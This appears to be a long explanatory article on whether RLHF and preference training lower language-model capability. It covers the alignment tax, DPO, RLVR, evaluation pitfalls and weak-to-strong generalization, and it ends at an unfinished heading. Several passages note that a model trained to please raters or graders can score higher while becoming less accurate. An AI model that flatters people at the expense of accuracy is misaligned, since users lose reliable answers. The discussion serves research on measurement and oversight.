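# Whether RLHF makes language models less capable, and what conformity to human style costs

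## The claim and the training methods it concerns

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. People compare answers that the model has written, a second network learns to predict which ones they choose, and further training moves the model towards answers that the second network scores highly. The method became widely known through ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in 2022, and it is still one stage in training modern assistants. Researchers who worked on such training worried early on that improving a model's behaviour might make it worse at other things. A stronger version of this worry is that the loss is greatest when training pushes a model to write, speak or reason as a person would.

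Discussions of this worry often run three claims together, and evidence for one of them may be no evidence at all for the others.

The side-effect claim is that RLHF makes a model worse at tasks the training does not target. For example, a model trained to be a helpful assistant might get worse at translation or reading comprehension. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced the InstructGPT models, reported drops of this kind on several public benchmarks. The claim does not require human taste to be bad, because training a network on almost anything new can make it worse at what it did well before.

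The narrower style claim is that making answers sound human lowers performance, whether through a friendly tone, a certain length, or reasoning steps that a person can follow. If that is right, performance should drop whenever something imposes the style, which a written instruction might do as well as RLHF.

According to the ceiling claim, human judgement limits what a model can learn, because an answer that is better than people can recognise earns no extra reward. The reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that having an expert judge whether an agent's action is good usually leads to "an impenetrable ceiling on the agent's performance". Such a ceiling can exist even if no score falls, since a model might improve throughout RLHF and still end up less capable than other training would have made it.

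### From raw text to preferred answers

Training starts with pretraining, in which a network processes a very large body of text and learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The product is a base model, which continues text but has not yet been trained to act as an assistant. Nathan Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), gives a good example. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B continues with George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, an executive order, an internet gambling law and some facts about the calendar of 2009. The model gives the right answer at once, but nothing in pretraining taught it to stop there.

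Post-training is the training a model gets after pretraining, and it usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who wrote examples of good answers. The researchers then trained GPT-3, their base model, to reproduce such answers on roughly 13,000 prompts. SFT works in much the same way as pretraining, but uses text that shows an assistant at work. During this stage the model does learn to write as particular people wrote.

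Next comes the reward model, a network that takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number. The contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and each ranking breaks down into pairs (nine answers make 36 pairs). From about 33,000 prompts the researchers obtained a large set of comparisons, and they trained the reward model to minimise this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

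Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the answer the rater preferred, $y_l$ is the one the rater rejected, and $r$ is the score. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. The formula uses the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance of preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores. People should choose the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time when it leads by one point, and about 88% when it leads by two. The loss is small when the reward model assigned a high probability to the raters' actual choices.

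Only differences between scores matter, so a score means nothing by itself. Each comparison records which answer the rater preferred, but not why. The rater may have chosen it because it was correct, clear, or polite and thorough-looking. The label is the same in each case, a preference for $y_w$, and the reward model has to learn from many examples what the preferred answers have in common.

In the last stage the model writes fresh answers to new prompts (about 31,000 of them for InstructGPT), the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the model to raise the scores. No human judges these answers. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the standard form of what the training maximises:

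$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi(y\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The symbol $\pi$ stands for the model in training, which reinforcement learning researchers call the policy. Prompts $x$ come from a collection $D$, and the model itself generates the answers $y$. The first term is the average score that the reward model gives those answers. The second is the KL penalty, which grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model made after SFT. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The reward model is only reliable on answers similar to those it was trained on, so without the penalty the policy will eventually produce badly written text that scores well. The penalty also keeps the model from producing only a few high-scoring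 answers.

This objective has an exact solution in theory. The ideal policy multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by $\exp(r/\beta)$, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give either of two answers, and one scores a point higher. With $\beta = 1$, the higher-scoring answer becomes about 2.7 times as likely as the other. With $\beta = 0.1$, it becomes about 22,000 times as likely, and the other answer almost never appears. So RLHF, in this idealised form, reweights answers that the model could already give. The formula does not show whether the disfavoured answers are permanently lost or only suppressed.

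The penalty is also limited because it measures change only on the prompts in $D$. The same weights handle every task, so an update that improves the model's answers to customers' requests may also change how it translates from French, and the objective does not penalize that change. Ouyang and colleagues responded by adding a term to the objective that rewards the model for continuing to predict pretraining text well.

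### Two related methods: DPO and RLVR

Many later experiments replace the reinforcement learning stage with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues derived from the exact solution above. That solution gives the ideal policy in terms of the reward. Rearranging it gives the reward in terms of the policy, as $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. This term cancels in the pairwise loss because both answers in a pair share a prompt, leaving a loss that applies directly to the language model. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, most strongly where the model has the pair in the wrong order. It needs neither a separate reward model nor newly generated answers, so DPO has the same goal as RLHF but trains the language model on a fixed set of comparisons.

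DPO also takes less compute than PPO. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), which describes an openly documented post-training project, compared the two and found similar average scores, with PPO slightly behind. The PPO run took about 28 hours on two machines, and the DPO run took about 4 hours on one. Anyone who wants to train dozens of models to isolate one variable will tend to choose DPO.

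The same project gave reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) its name. RLVR keeps the objective but replaces the reward model with a program that gives a fixed reward for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one. For a maths problem, the program extracts the final number and compares it with the known solution; for an instruction with a testable constraint, it checks whether the response meets the constraint. The reward does not depend on human taste. According to *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026), RLVR has become the dominant way to post-train reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer.

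Two of the smaller experiments in *Tülu 3* bear on the claims above. When Lambert and colleagues loosened the KL penalty during RLVR, which let the model move further from its starting point, its average score across all their tests usually fell. Those runs rewarded correctness, so a model can get worse at tasks it is not being trained on with no human preference involved. A drop after RLHF therefore does not by itself show that human preferences caused it. They also found that the model did better on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, when they rewarded correctness alone than when they added the reward model's preference score. This is only one task, and they attributed the result to noise in the scores, but it is the sort of result we would expect if the ceiling claim were true.

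Older writing often uses "RLHF" to mean all of post-training, which was nearly accurate in 2022. In the November 2026 version of the textbook, Lambert treats preference training as one of three parts, between SFT and RLVR. He says it mostly changes style, with a smaller gain in capabilities. Comparing a recent base model with the assistant built on it therefore measures the combined effect of all three parts, and separating their effects requires checkpoints from between the stages.

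### The alignment tax

Performance lost in this way is usually called the "alignment tax", a phrase older than RLHF for chatbots. Wiktionary traces it to an August 2019 talk by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on AI risk. Christiano meant a possible tension between an AI that robustly tries to do what its user wants and an AI that is competent, and benchmark scores were at most a small part of this. He called the tax the "cost that I incur if I insist on alignment", and much of the talk, published as *Current work in AI alignment* (2020), was about ways to reduce it.

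*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), an Anthropic paper often cited for the term "alignment tax", measured the effect of a prompt, not of RLHF. The researchers ran the same tests with and without a 4,600-word prompt of invented conversations with an assistant that was always polite, helpful and accurate. On two sets of Python programming problems, the smaller models did markedly worse with the prompt, while the models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did better. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the prompt caused a small loss that did not depend much on model size. Changes in the formatting of the Lambada questions moved the scores far more than the prompt did, so small taxes can be hard to detect. Askell and colleagues added that more intensive methods might still reduce performance.

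At about the same time, Ouyang and colleagues applied the term to RLHF itself, which is now its ordinary sense. Its meaning has narrowed from what is given up to have an AI that is on one's side to what is given up to have one that people like. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025), for instance, uses "tax" to mean what a model loses by catering to human preferences, and illustrates it with a logic puzzle about parked cars that tests whether a model can keep track of a conversation over several turns.

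In his essay *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, who co-led the InstructGPT project, described three downsides of aligning a model. A development tax is the effort and money that alignment takes, including researchers, computing and payments to raters. His rough guess was that InstructGPT cost 5% to 20% as much as developing GPT-3. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay before release, which was about nine months for GPT-3 and had since fallen to about three. A performance tax is any loss of capability in the aligned model compared with the unaligned one, and it is the only one of the three that bears on whether RLHF makes a model less capable.

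Leike defined the performance tax one capability at a time, and the published scores of the largest *Tülu 3* model show why that is sensible. On MATH, a set of competition problems, its score fell from 63.4 after SFT to 59.9 after DPO. Over the same step its average across all tests other than safety rose from 76.3 to 79.0. Preference training had imposed a tax on competition maths and paid a bonus on the whole. (RLVR then lifted the MATH score to 67.3.)

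Leike also proposed measuring the alignment tax by how much extra computing the aligned model needs, when answering, to get back to its old benchmark score, rather than by the points it lost. If it needs T% more, the tax is T%. A model that must always write two answers and keep the better one (best-of-2 sampling) has a tax of 100%. Leike put the tax for using best-of-4 on a tenth of all tasks at 40%, but counting only the additional answers, as in the best-of-2 case, would make it 30%.

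This unit is useful because it translates into money, and Leike thought that even a 10% tax could be prohibitive in a competitive market. It works less well when the better answer is hard to pick out, as with an essay rather than a program that has tests. It also works less well when the aligned model has stopped producing the right answer, because no amount of resampling will recover it and the tax has no finite value. A performance tax can also be negative. Leike believed it was strongly negative for everyday usability because base models are so awkward to get work out of, as the example of the president in 2006 illustrates.

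### Style, content and what raters choose

Testing the style claim requires separating response style, which is an answer's length, tone, register and formatting, from content, which is what the answer asserts. Suppose someone asks at what temperature water boils at sea level. The replies "100 °C" and "Great question! At sea level, water boils at 100 °C. Let me know if there's anything else you'd like to know!" have the same content but differ in style. A third reply with the same cheerful wording but the figure 90 °C would match the second in style but not in content. A rater who likes cheerful wording and does not know the boiling point might well choose the third reply over the first.

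The separation is not always this clean. "I think it's about 100 °C" sounds more modest, but it also states lower confidence, which matters when measuring how well confidence matches accuracy. Adding an explanation makes an answer longer and also adds claims that can be wrong. The separation is even harder to make on hard problems, because the model does its working in the text before the final answer. Requiring that text to be brief, or its steps to read like a person's, may therefore change the result as well as the wording.

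"Human style" can mean the way people write or the way they like others to write. The first meaning mostly describes the stages before RLHF. Pretraining fits the model to what people in general have written, and SFT fits it to demonstrations that a small group wrote on request. In RLHF, raters choose the responses they like to read instead of writing their own, and people often like to read things they would not write themselves. For example, few people would answer a friend's question with a heading and five bullet points.

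Rafailov and colleagues argue that preference training is meant to move a model away from typical human output. A model should know about a misconception that half of all people share, they write, but nobody wants it to assert that misconception in half of its answers. Likewise, it should understand common programming mistakes but write code like that of the rare good programmer. On some measures, post-training does make models less human-like.

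RLHF also trains a model toward the tastes of particular people. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that InstructGPT follows the stated preferences of their contractors and of the researchers who instructed them, and did not claim that it captured human values more broadly. Researchers could therefore say they are studying "human style" whether they train a model to imitate ordinary human prose or to please a panel of raters, but there is no reason to expect the same loss of capability from each.

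## What evidence would show a loss of capability

The cleanest way to test these claims would be to train one base model twice with the same prompts, algorithm and amount of training, changing only the human signal. For the style claim, one copy could learn from friendly, chatty answers and the other from plain answers with the same content. For the ceiling claim, one copy could be rewarded for answers that people prefer and the other for correct answers. Researchers would repeat both runs with several random seeds, which fix the data order and other chance elements of training. They would then score every copy on tasks that neither run had targeted.

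The second run is a matched control that separates the effect of the human signal from the drift that almost any further training causes. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (Han, 2026) came close to this design by changing only the text of the target answers between runs. The control should also move the model about as far from its starting point as the main run does, since a run that barely changes the model will do little damage.

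### What weaker designs leave open

Few studies meet this standard. The easiest comparison is between a released base model and the assistant built on it. This mixes the effects of every stage of post-training, so a loss from one stage can cancel a gain from another.

Comparing a model before and after preference training alone is better, but it still lacks a control. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) makes this comparison for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The model's average on five general tests fell by 5.35 points after training on a full set of human comparisons about helpfulness, but by only 2.09 after training on a random selection of them. Helpfulness improved by 3.76 points with the full set and 3.16 with the selection. A random selection should contain much the same preferences as the full set, so the extra loss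 probably comes from the extra training, and even the 2.09-point loss might be ordinary drift.

Single runs are also unreliable. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested nine models 20 times each, changing only the seed used to sample answers. Scores had standard deviations of 5 to 15 points and varied most on two maths competitions of 30 and 40 problems, where one answer is worth about three points. They recommend averaging at least ten runs on tests this small. Repeating the training adds more variation. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained a small model eight times with a form of DPO, using machine-written preferences about financial documents. One task that the preferences did not cover was sorting queries into five categories. Accuracy on it fell in all eight runs, from 94% to between 49% and 77%,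 so a study with one run could have reported a loss as small as 17 points or as large as 45.

A result of "no significant difference" does not show that no capability was lost, because a small or noisy test may have missed the loss. Yuan therefore used an equivalence test. Before the main runs, Yuan set a margin of 5 points either way and counted an ability as preserved only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the change lay inside it. Two changes that an ordinary report might have called small had different results on this test. Scores for extracting details from a passage fell by 0.55 points and passed. Scores for writing structured commands for software tools fell by 3.52 points and failed, because one of the intervals reached −5.31.

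A model's average score can stay about the same while its scores on individual exams change. In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the base model averaged 73.7% on multiple-choice exams and the version after RLHF averaged 74.0%. But the score fell from 90.0% to 76.7% in microeconomics and rose from 20% to 32% on a maths competition. These changes amount to four of 30 questions and three of 25, so they may be noise.

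*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) counts the questions that a model got right before training and wrong afterwards, and separately counts those it got wrong before and right afterwards. The researchers reason that remembering one American president does not make up for forgetting another. They also subtract the changes that guessing would produce. If a model scores 70% both before and after training on four-option questions, their formula estimates that 3% of all questions went from a lucky guess to a wrong answer.

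### How a score can mislead

Even a well-controlled experiment can go wrong when researchers score the answers, because common confounds can create an apparent loss of capability or hide a real one.

A base model given a bare question may answer it and then carry on into another question. Harmon and colleagues therefore showed base models a few worked examples, solely to teach the answer format, and told the software where to stop. Chat models don't need this help, so researchers who give both the same bare question will underrate the base model and may miss a loss of capability. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning and found that most had understated the starting model's score. In several cases, the trained model was worse than the properly tested starting model. OpenAI compared its two GPT-4 models only on multiple-choice questions because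 its way of collecting free-response answers probably favoured the model that could follow instructions.

Most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, including refusals, hedges and "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) imagine two similar models, one that expresses uncertainty and one that always guesses, and the one that guesses scores higher. So if RLHF makes a model more cautious, its score can drop without any change in its knowledge. *Probing Memes in LLMs* (2026), for example, scores "not attempted" the same as "incorrect" on a set of short factual questions.

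Answer-extraction scripts cause some of the largest errors. A script typically searches for a phrase such as "Final answer:" and compares what follows with the known solution. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) compared this method, across 36 models and 15 tasks, with a judge model that agreed with human markers 97.5% of the time. The script scored Llama-3 70B about 30 points too low on open-ended maths, almost entirely because it could not find the answers. Three of the Gemma-3 models followed the required format almost perfectly on reading tasks but still lost 28 to 31 points, often because their wordy answers did not match the short reference text closely enough. If a model were trained to be more talkative, scoring it this way would show a large "alignment tax" even if its answers were just as correct as before.

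Strict scoring can make a difference in answer format look like a loss of capability. Under Yuan's strict scorer, accuracy on the extraction task fell to 62% partway through training. Under a more tolerant one, which accepted "1" for "Item 1", it was 99%. The loss on the sorting task remained under tolerant scoring, which makes it more credible. Scoring problems also affect much stronger models. In *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026), which uses problems from a linguistics olympiad, better parsing raised a Claude Opus model's score from 61.0 to 75.1.

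Researchers also disagree about how to score answers that a script can't read. *More Accurate or More Efficient?* (2026) counts them as wrong, while *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) leaves them out of the accuracy figure. Counting them as wrong can show a loss of capability where there is none, but leaving them out can hide a real loss if the unreadable answers are mostly to hard questions. The choice matters a great deal when many answers are unreadable. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) left out an average of 17% of responses for this reason.

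Differences in answer length are harder to handle. If a grader checks for ten facts, an 80-word answer will probably cover fewer of them than a 400-word answer from a model that knows just as much. Asking both models for the same length is a reasonable control. Adjusting for length statistically is riskier because the training itself changed the length, as Han found. But when the extra words contain the model's working, equalising length removes part of the effect under study. It seems best to report results both at each model's natural length and at a fixed length.

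Finally, some answers need a person or another model to grade them, and the grader's preferences can affect the score. Kalai and colleagues note that model graders sometimes accept long answers that are wrong. A model trained to please readers could therefore score higher while becoming less accurate. Tasks with checkable answers avoid most of this problem, but they leave out much of what people use assistants for.

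### Gone, unexpressed or unanswered

If the score is still lower after all these checks, the model may have lost the knowledge or skill, may still have it but produce it less often, or may be answering a different share of the questions. In all three cases, a user who asks once may get no useful answer, but the remedies differ, and only the first is a loss of capability in the strict sense.

The main test for whether an ability is gone is to try to recover it. Researchers can give the model a better prompt, or retrain it briefly on a few examples, and see whether the old performance returns. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) states that if a few examples in the prompt restore an ability, training had suppressed it, not erased it. The retraining examples must not contain the test answers, and recovery should be much quicker than teaching the skill to a model that never had it.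 Otherwise the experiment may show only that the model can learn the skill again. A failed recovery is weaker evidence than a successful one, because a different prompt might have worked. Harmon and colleagues acknowledge that what they count as forgetting may be knowledge that their test failed to draw out.

Sampling many answers to each question helps to find abilities that a model still has but rarely uses. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ answers is right. If each answer is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, then

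$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose training lowers a model's chance of answering a question correctly from 50% to 5%. Judged on a single attempt, the model looks almost incapable, but it has about a 96% chance of succeeding at least once in 64 attempts. If its chance per attempt had fallen to zero, more attempts would not help. *Mirage or Method?*, an ICLR 2026 paper, uses pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, to measure whether a pretrained model can already do a task before reinforcement learning begins.

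Pass@k can overstate or understate what a model can do. Random guessing on a four-option question succeeds at least once in ten attempts about 94% of the time, so a high pass@k on such questions means very little. Training can also make an answer too rare to find by sampling. In the earlier idealised example, where a one-point difference in reward made one answer 22,000 times as likely as another, a few hundred samples would almost certainly miss the disfavoured answer even though the model could still give it.

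According to *Direct Hidden-State Alignment* (2026), Yue and colleagues (2025) studied RLVR by measuring how many problems models solve with repeated sampling, while Wen and colleagues (2026) also checked the intermediate steps and reported that training had expanded the model's reasoning. Faulty working can still lead to a correct final number, so for maths it makes sense to check both the working and the answer.

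When the model may be answering a different share of the questions, the remedy is to split the score into an answer rate and an accuracy when answering. Take a test with 100 questions:

| | Base model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answered | 100 | 85 |
| Right | 70 | 68 |
| Wrong | 30 | 17 |
| Overall score | 70% | 68% |
| Accuracy when answering | 70% | 80% |

The 2-point fall in the overall score, which looks like a small alignment tax, is the net result of two larger changes. Leaving 15 of the 100 questions unanswered lowers the score by 10.5 points, given the old accuracy of 70%, and higher accuracy on the other 85 raises it by 8.5. If a point were deducted for each wrong answer, the base model would score 40 and the trained model 51.

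The rise from 70% to 80% doesn't establish that the model improved, because the base model answered all 100 questions and the trained model answered only 85. If the base model got only 2 of the 15 skipped questions right, it got 68 of the other 85 right, the same as the trained model, and training may have taught the model only when to skip a question. If the base model got 12 of the 15 right, it got only 58 of the other 85 right, so the trained model gained 10 there but withheld as many as 12 answers that it may still know. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to compare the models on the 85 questions that both answered, then make the trained model answer the other 15.

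Real differences of this kind can be much larger. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on short factual questions. One answered 24% of the questions correctly and declined to answer 1%, while the other answered 22% correctly and declined to answer 52%. On the questions they did answer, they were right about 24% and 46% of the time, respectively. Ranking them by overall score would put the model that gave more wrong answers first. These are separate models, not one model before and after training.

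### Results for and against

These results would count in favour of the claim that training on human preferences or human style lowers capability:

- Across several seeds, models trained on the human signal do worse on untargeted tasks than matched controls, even when the scoring accepts any format and both models must answer every question.
- The loss grows as the style becomes more human-like while the content of the training answers stays the same.
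- The missing ability does not return with better prompts, many samples or brief retraining. This would support the stronger claim that the ability is gone.
- A model rewarded for correctness keeps improving after an otherwise identical model rewarded for human approval has levelled off, which would support the ceiling claim in particular.

These would count against it:

- The matched controls lose just as much, so the cause is further training in general.
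- The gap disappears once the base model gets example prompts, or once the scorer can read the new answers.
- The lower score comes entirely from questions that the model declined, and it answers them as well as before when required to.
- On a wide range of tasks, the whole confidence interval for the difference between the two runs lies inside a narrow margin that the researchers set in advance.

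## Learning from a stronger teacher and from a weaker one

Many worries about RLHF come from comparing it with supervised learning, the standard way to train a neural network, in which every training example comes with an answer. To teach a network to recognise animals, researchers collect photographs, have people write down which animal each one shows, and adjust the network to lower this loss:

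$$-\log p(y\mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the photograph, $y$ is the label, and $p$ is the probability that the network gives to that label. The loss is zero when $p$ is 1 and grows as $p$ shrinks. It does not depend on which animal is really in the photograph, so if someone has labelled a wolf as a husky, the loss falls as the network gives "husky" a higher probability.

This is usually harmless because the labeller knows far more than the network. An untrained network choosing among ten animals is right about 10% of the time, so a labeller who is right 95% of the time is an excellent guide. Researchers treat the label as the truth, so any move towards it counts as an improvement. They usually test the network against answers from the same labellers, so if 5% of those answers are wrong, a network that never makes a mistake will score 95%.

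In distillation the teacher is another model. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (Boix-Adserà, 2024) defines it as replacing a complicated model with a simpler one that approximates it. Averaging the predictions of many models almost always improves performance, but it can cost too much to offer to many users. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, therefore trained a single model to reproduce the predictions of the whole group, and improved the acoustic model of a widely used commercial system. The student (the model in training) usually learns the teacher's full set of probabilities. "90% husky, 9% wolf, 1% cat" is more informative than "husky" because it also shows which mistakes are reasonable. A student that matches its teacher is a success, since the aim is to get the same performance for less money.

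Imitation learning applies the same idea to actions. A network learns to predict what an expert would do next, such as the move a strong chess player would make or the reply a contractor would write to a customer. SFT is a form of imitation learning.

### When the student is ahead

Suppose a model answers 85% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, and researchers then train it on answers from a supervisor who gets 75% right. If the model learns to copy the supervisor perfectly, its accuracy falls by ten percentage points.

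If the model and its supervisor make their mistakes independently, they agree on 67.5% of the questions at the start (both are right on 63.75% and both are wrong on 3.75%). Training raises this to 100%, so anyone who measures only agreement with the supervisor will see a gain of 32.5 percentage points while the model is getting worse.

Whether a model is ahead of its raters depends on the task. Raters are always the stronger teacher on whether a reply sounds friendly, however capable the model is, because their opinion is the standard. But the model may be well ahead of them at judging whether a long proof is valid. One RLHF run can include both kinds of question, and the reward model reduces both to a single score.

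A student can sometimes surpass a weaker teacher, depending largely on what kind of mistakes the teacher makes. Suppose two proofreaders check the spelling in thousands of documents, and each is right 75% of the time. One knows how to spell but is tired and makes mistakes at random. The other is wrong about how to spell a quarter of the words, and so always accepts "accomodate", for example.

A student can become more accurate than the tired proofreader, because the most common mark for each word is still the right one if there are enough marks. With three marks per word, the majority is right about 84% of the time, with eleven about 97%, and with several hundred almost always. The other proofreader has marked every "accomodate" as correct, so more documents only reinforce the mistake, and a student that learns these marks faithfully stops at 75%. Our model that began at 85% would therefore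 gain up to 15 points by learning from the tired proofreader and lose ten by learning from the other, although the two proofreaders are equally accurate.

### Chess models that beat the players they learned from

The student has to choose the most common mark to become more accurate than the tired proofreader. If it reproduces the marks in proportion to how often they appear, it will also be wrong a quarter of the time. In language models, a setting called temperature controls this. The standard version raises each probability to the power $1/T$, where $T$ is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. A model that gives the right mark a probability of 75% at temperature 1 gives it 90% at temperature 0.5 and about 99% at 0.25.

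In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) use "transcendence" to mean that a model outperforms every expert whose data it learned from. They prove that, in an idealised setting where each expert is equally likely to have labelled any example, a model sampled at temperature 1 can't do this. Its output is the average of the experts' outputs, so its average reward is the average of theirs, which can't exceed the best expert's. Lowering the temperature turns the average into something close to a majority vote, which can outperform the best expert.

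The researchers tested this with chess, using about a billion human games from the website Lichess. They trained small language models on the written moves, using only games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models were not given the board, the rules or anyone's rating. Each model played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three levels of strength, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

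At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. The improvement came mostly from a few positions. By Stockfish's estimate, the low temperature raised the 1000 model's chance of winning by only 2.15 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players usually make reasonable moves but blunder in different ways, so a vote among them removes the blunders.

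The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues found less variety in those players' moves, at least in the positions common enough to measure. They suggest that a 1000-rated player is like a 1500-rated player who makes random slips, but that the same isn't true of a 1500-rated player compared with a 2000-rated one. If so, the stronger players share their remaining mistakes, which voting can't remove. The researchers add that their models only remove errors, and that they have no evidence of the models finding solutions that a human expert could not have found.

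RLHF also works somewhat like a vote. Suppose three-quarters of raters prefer answer A to answer B. A reward model that fits these choices exactly scores A higher by $\log 3$, or about 1.1 points. With $\beta = 0.1$, the ideal policy then multiplies the odds of A against B by $3^{10}$, or about 59,000, so a modest majority among the raters becomes near certainty in the model. This helps when the minority made a mistake, but does harm when the majority shares a false belief.

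### A weak model as supervisor

It is hard to study people supervising a model that knows more than they do, because researchers need to know the right answers themselves to measure the result. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, got around this at OpenAI by using a small model in place of the human. They trained the small model on correct labels and had it label new examples. Then they fine-tuned a much larger base model on the small model's labels, mistakes included. Finally, they fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct labels to find out how well it could have done. They call the main result the performance gap recovered (PGR):

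$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's score} - \text{supervisor's score}}{\text{ceiling score} - \text{supervisor's score}}$$

The ceiling score comes from the copy trained on correct labels. In a side experiment on image recognition, the supervisor scored 56.6%, the student 64.2% and the ceiling model 74.9%. The student recovered 7.6 of a possible 18.3 points, a PGR of 41.5%. In the earlier example of the 85% model and the 75% supervisor, a PGR of zero would mean a final score of 75%, and a PGR of 50% would mean 80%.

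The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family, and the largest had about ten million times the pretraining compute of the smallest.

| Task | PGR with plain fine-tuning | What raised it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions, in yes-or-no form | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | An extra loss term that rewards confidence: from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and largest student |
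| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, above 40% for some small gaps | Training a chain of models, each slightly larger than the last |
| Predicting which ChatGPT answer people prefer | Roughly 10%, almost never above 20% | Extra training on the text of the answers, without the preferences: up by 10 to 20 points |

Students beat their supervisors in almost every case, so the supervisor's level is not a strict ceiling. But the results were worst on reward modelling, the task closest to RLHF. At a PGR of 10%, the model in our example would finish at 76%, losing nine points of its ten-point lead over its supervisor.

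Burns and colleagues conclude that plain RLHF will probably scale poorly to models that are better than people. The reward-modelling result supports this only by analogy, because the supervisor was a small model predicting human preferences, which were treated as the correct labels. The experiment did not measure how much capability a model loses by conforming to human preferences. The researchers also did not train an assistant against the reward model. A low PGR means that the student fell well short of a copy trained on better labels, but it does not show that training made the student worse, because PGR does not use the student's own earlier score.

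They also tested a version of the proofreader example with science questions. They built supervisors from a subset of the features available to the student, so that the student could reproduce every mistake. These students did little better than their supervisors. When they instead made equally accurate labels by flipping correct ones at random, students did far better than the labels they were trained on. In an extreme test, they made copying trivial by adding the supervisor's verdict to the question, in the form "I think this is incorrect. What do you think?" Average PGR fell from around 20% to 0.2%.

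This is a bad sign for human supervision. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they are probably good at predicting human mistakes. They have had much less practice predicting those of small language models. In the main experiments, larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller students did. Burns and colleagues say the results may therefore be too optimistic. They also caution that the large models' pretraining data probably included similar questions with good human answers, and that such knowledge may be unusually easy to draw out.

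The extra loss term in the table gives the student some protection against copying:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(f, f_w) + \alpha\,\mathrm{CE}(f, \hat f)$$

CE is cross-entropy, the general form of the loss at the start of this section. The student's prediction is $f$, the supervisor's label is $f_w$, and $\hat f$ is the student's prediction rounded to yes or no. The weight $\alpha$ rises to 0.75 for the largest students, so $\hat f$ eventually counts three times as much as the supervisor's label. Giving $\hat f$ this much weight makes sense only when the student is far more capable than the supervisor, and the method did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning for smaller students.

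Stopping training early also helps. When the gap between the teacher and the student was large, the student's true accuracy often rose and then fell before the student had seen all the training data once. Stopping at the best moment would have added about 5 points of PGR in reward modelling and about 15 points on the language questions, though finding that moment requires the correct labels. The KL penalty in RLHF may partly have the same effect, since a model that stays close to its starting point can't copy all of its raters' mistakes.

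Later theory supports much of this. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives upper and lower bounds on the student's errors and traces the main limits to the weak teacher and the training objective. The teacher needs to be accurate and well calibrated (its confidence should match how often it is right), and the student should not train on the teacher's labels for too long. For tasks that predict a quantity, the paper also proves that under certain assumptions the student's error is lower than the teacher's by at least the amount by which they disagree, so roughly speaking, whatever the student fails to copy was error.

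*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) treats weak-to-strong generalization as drawing out knowledge already latent in the strong model, and *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) examines how pretraining contributes to it. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses distillation in which the student learns from its own answers. *Trust Functions* (2026) reports nearly lossless results from learning when to trust the weak teacher. If that result carries over to human supervisors, the losses in the earlier experiments have more to do with plain fine-tuning than with any limit on what weak labels can teach.

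### Go without human games

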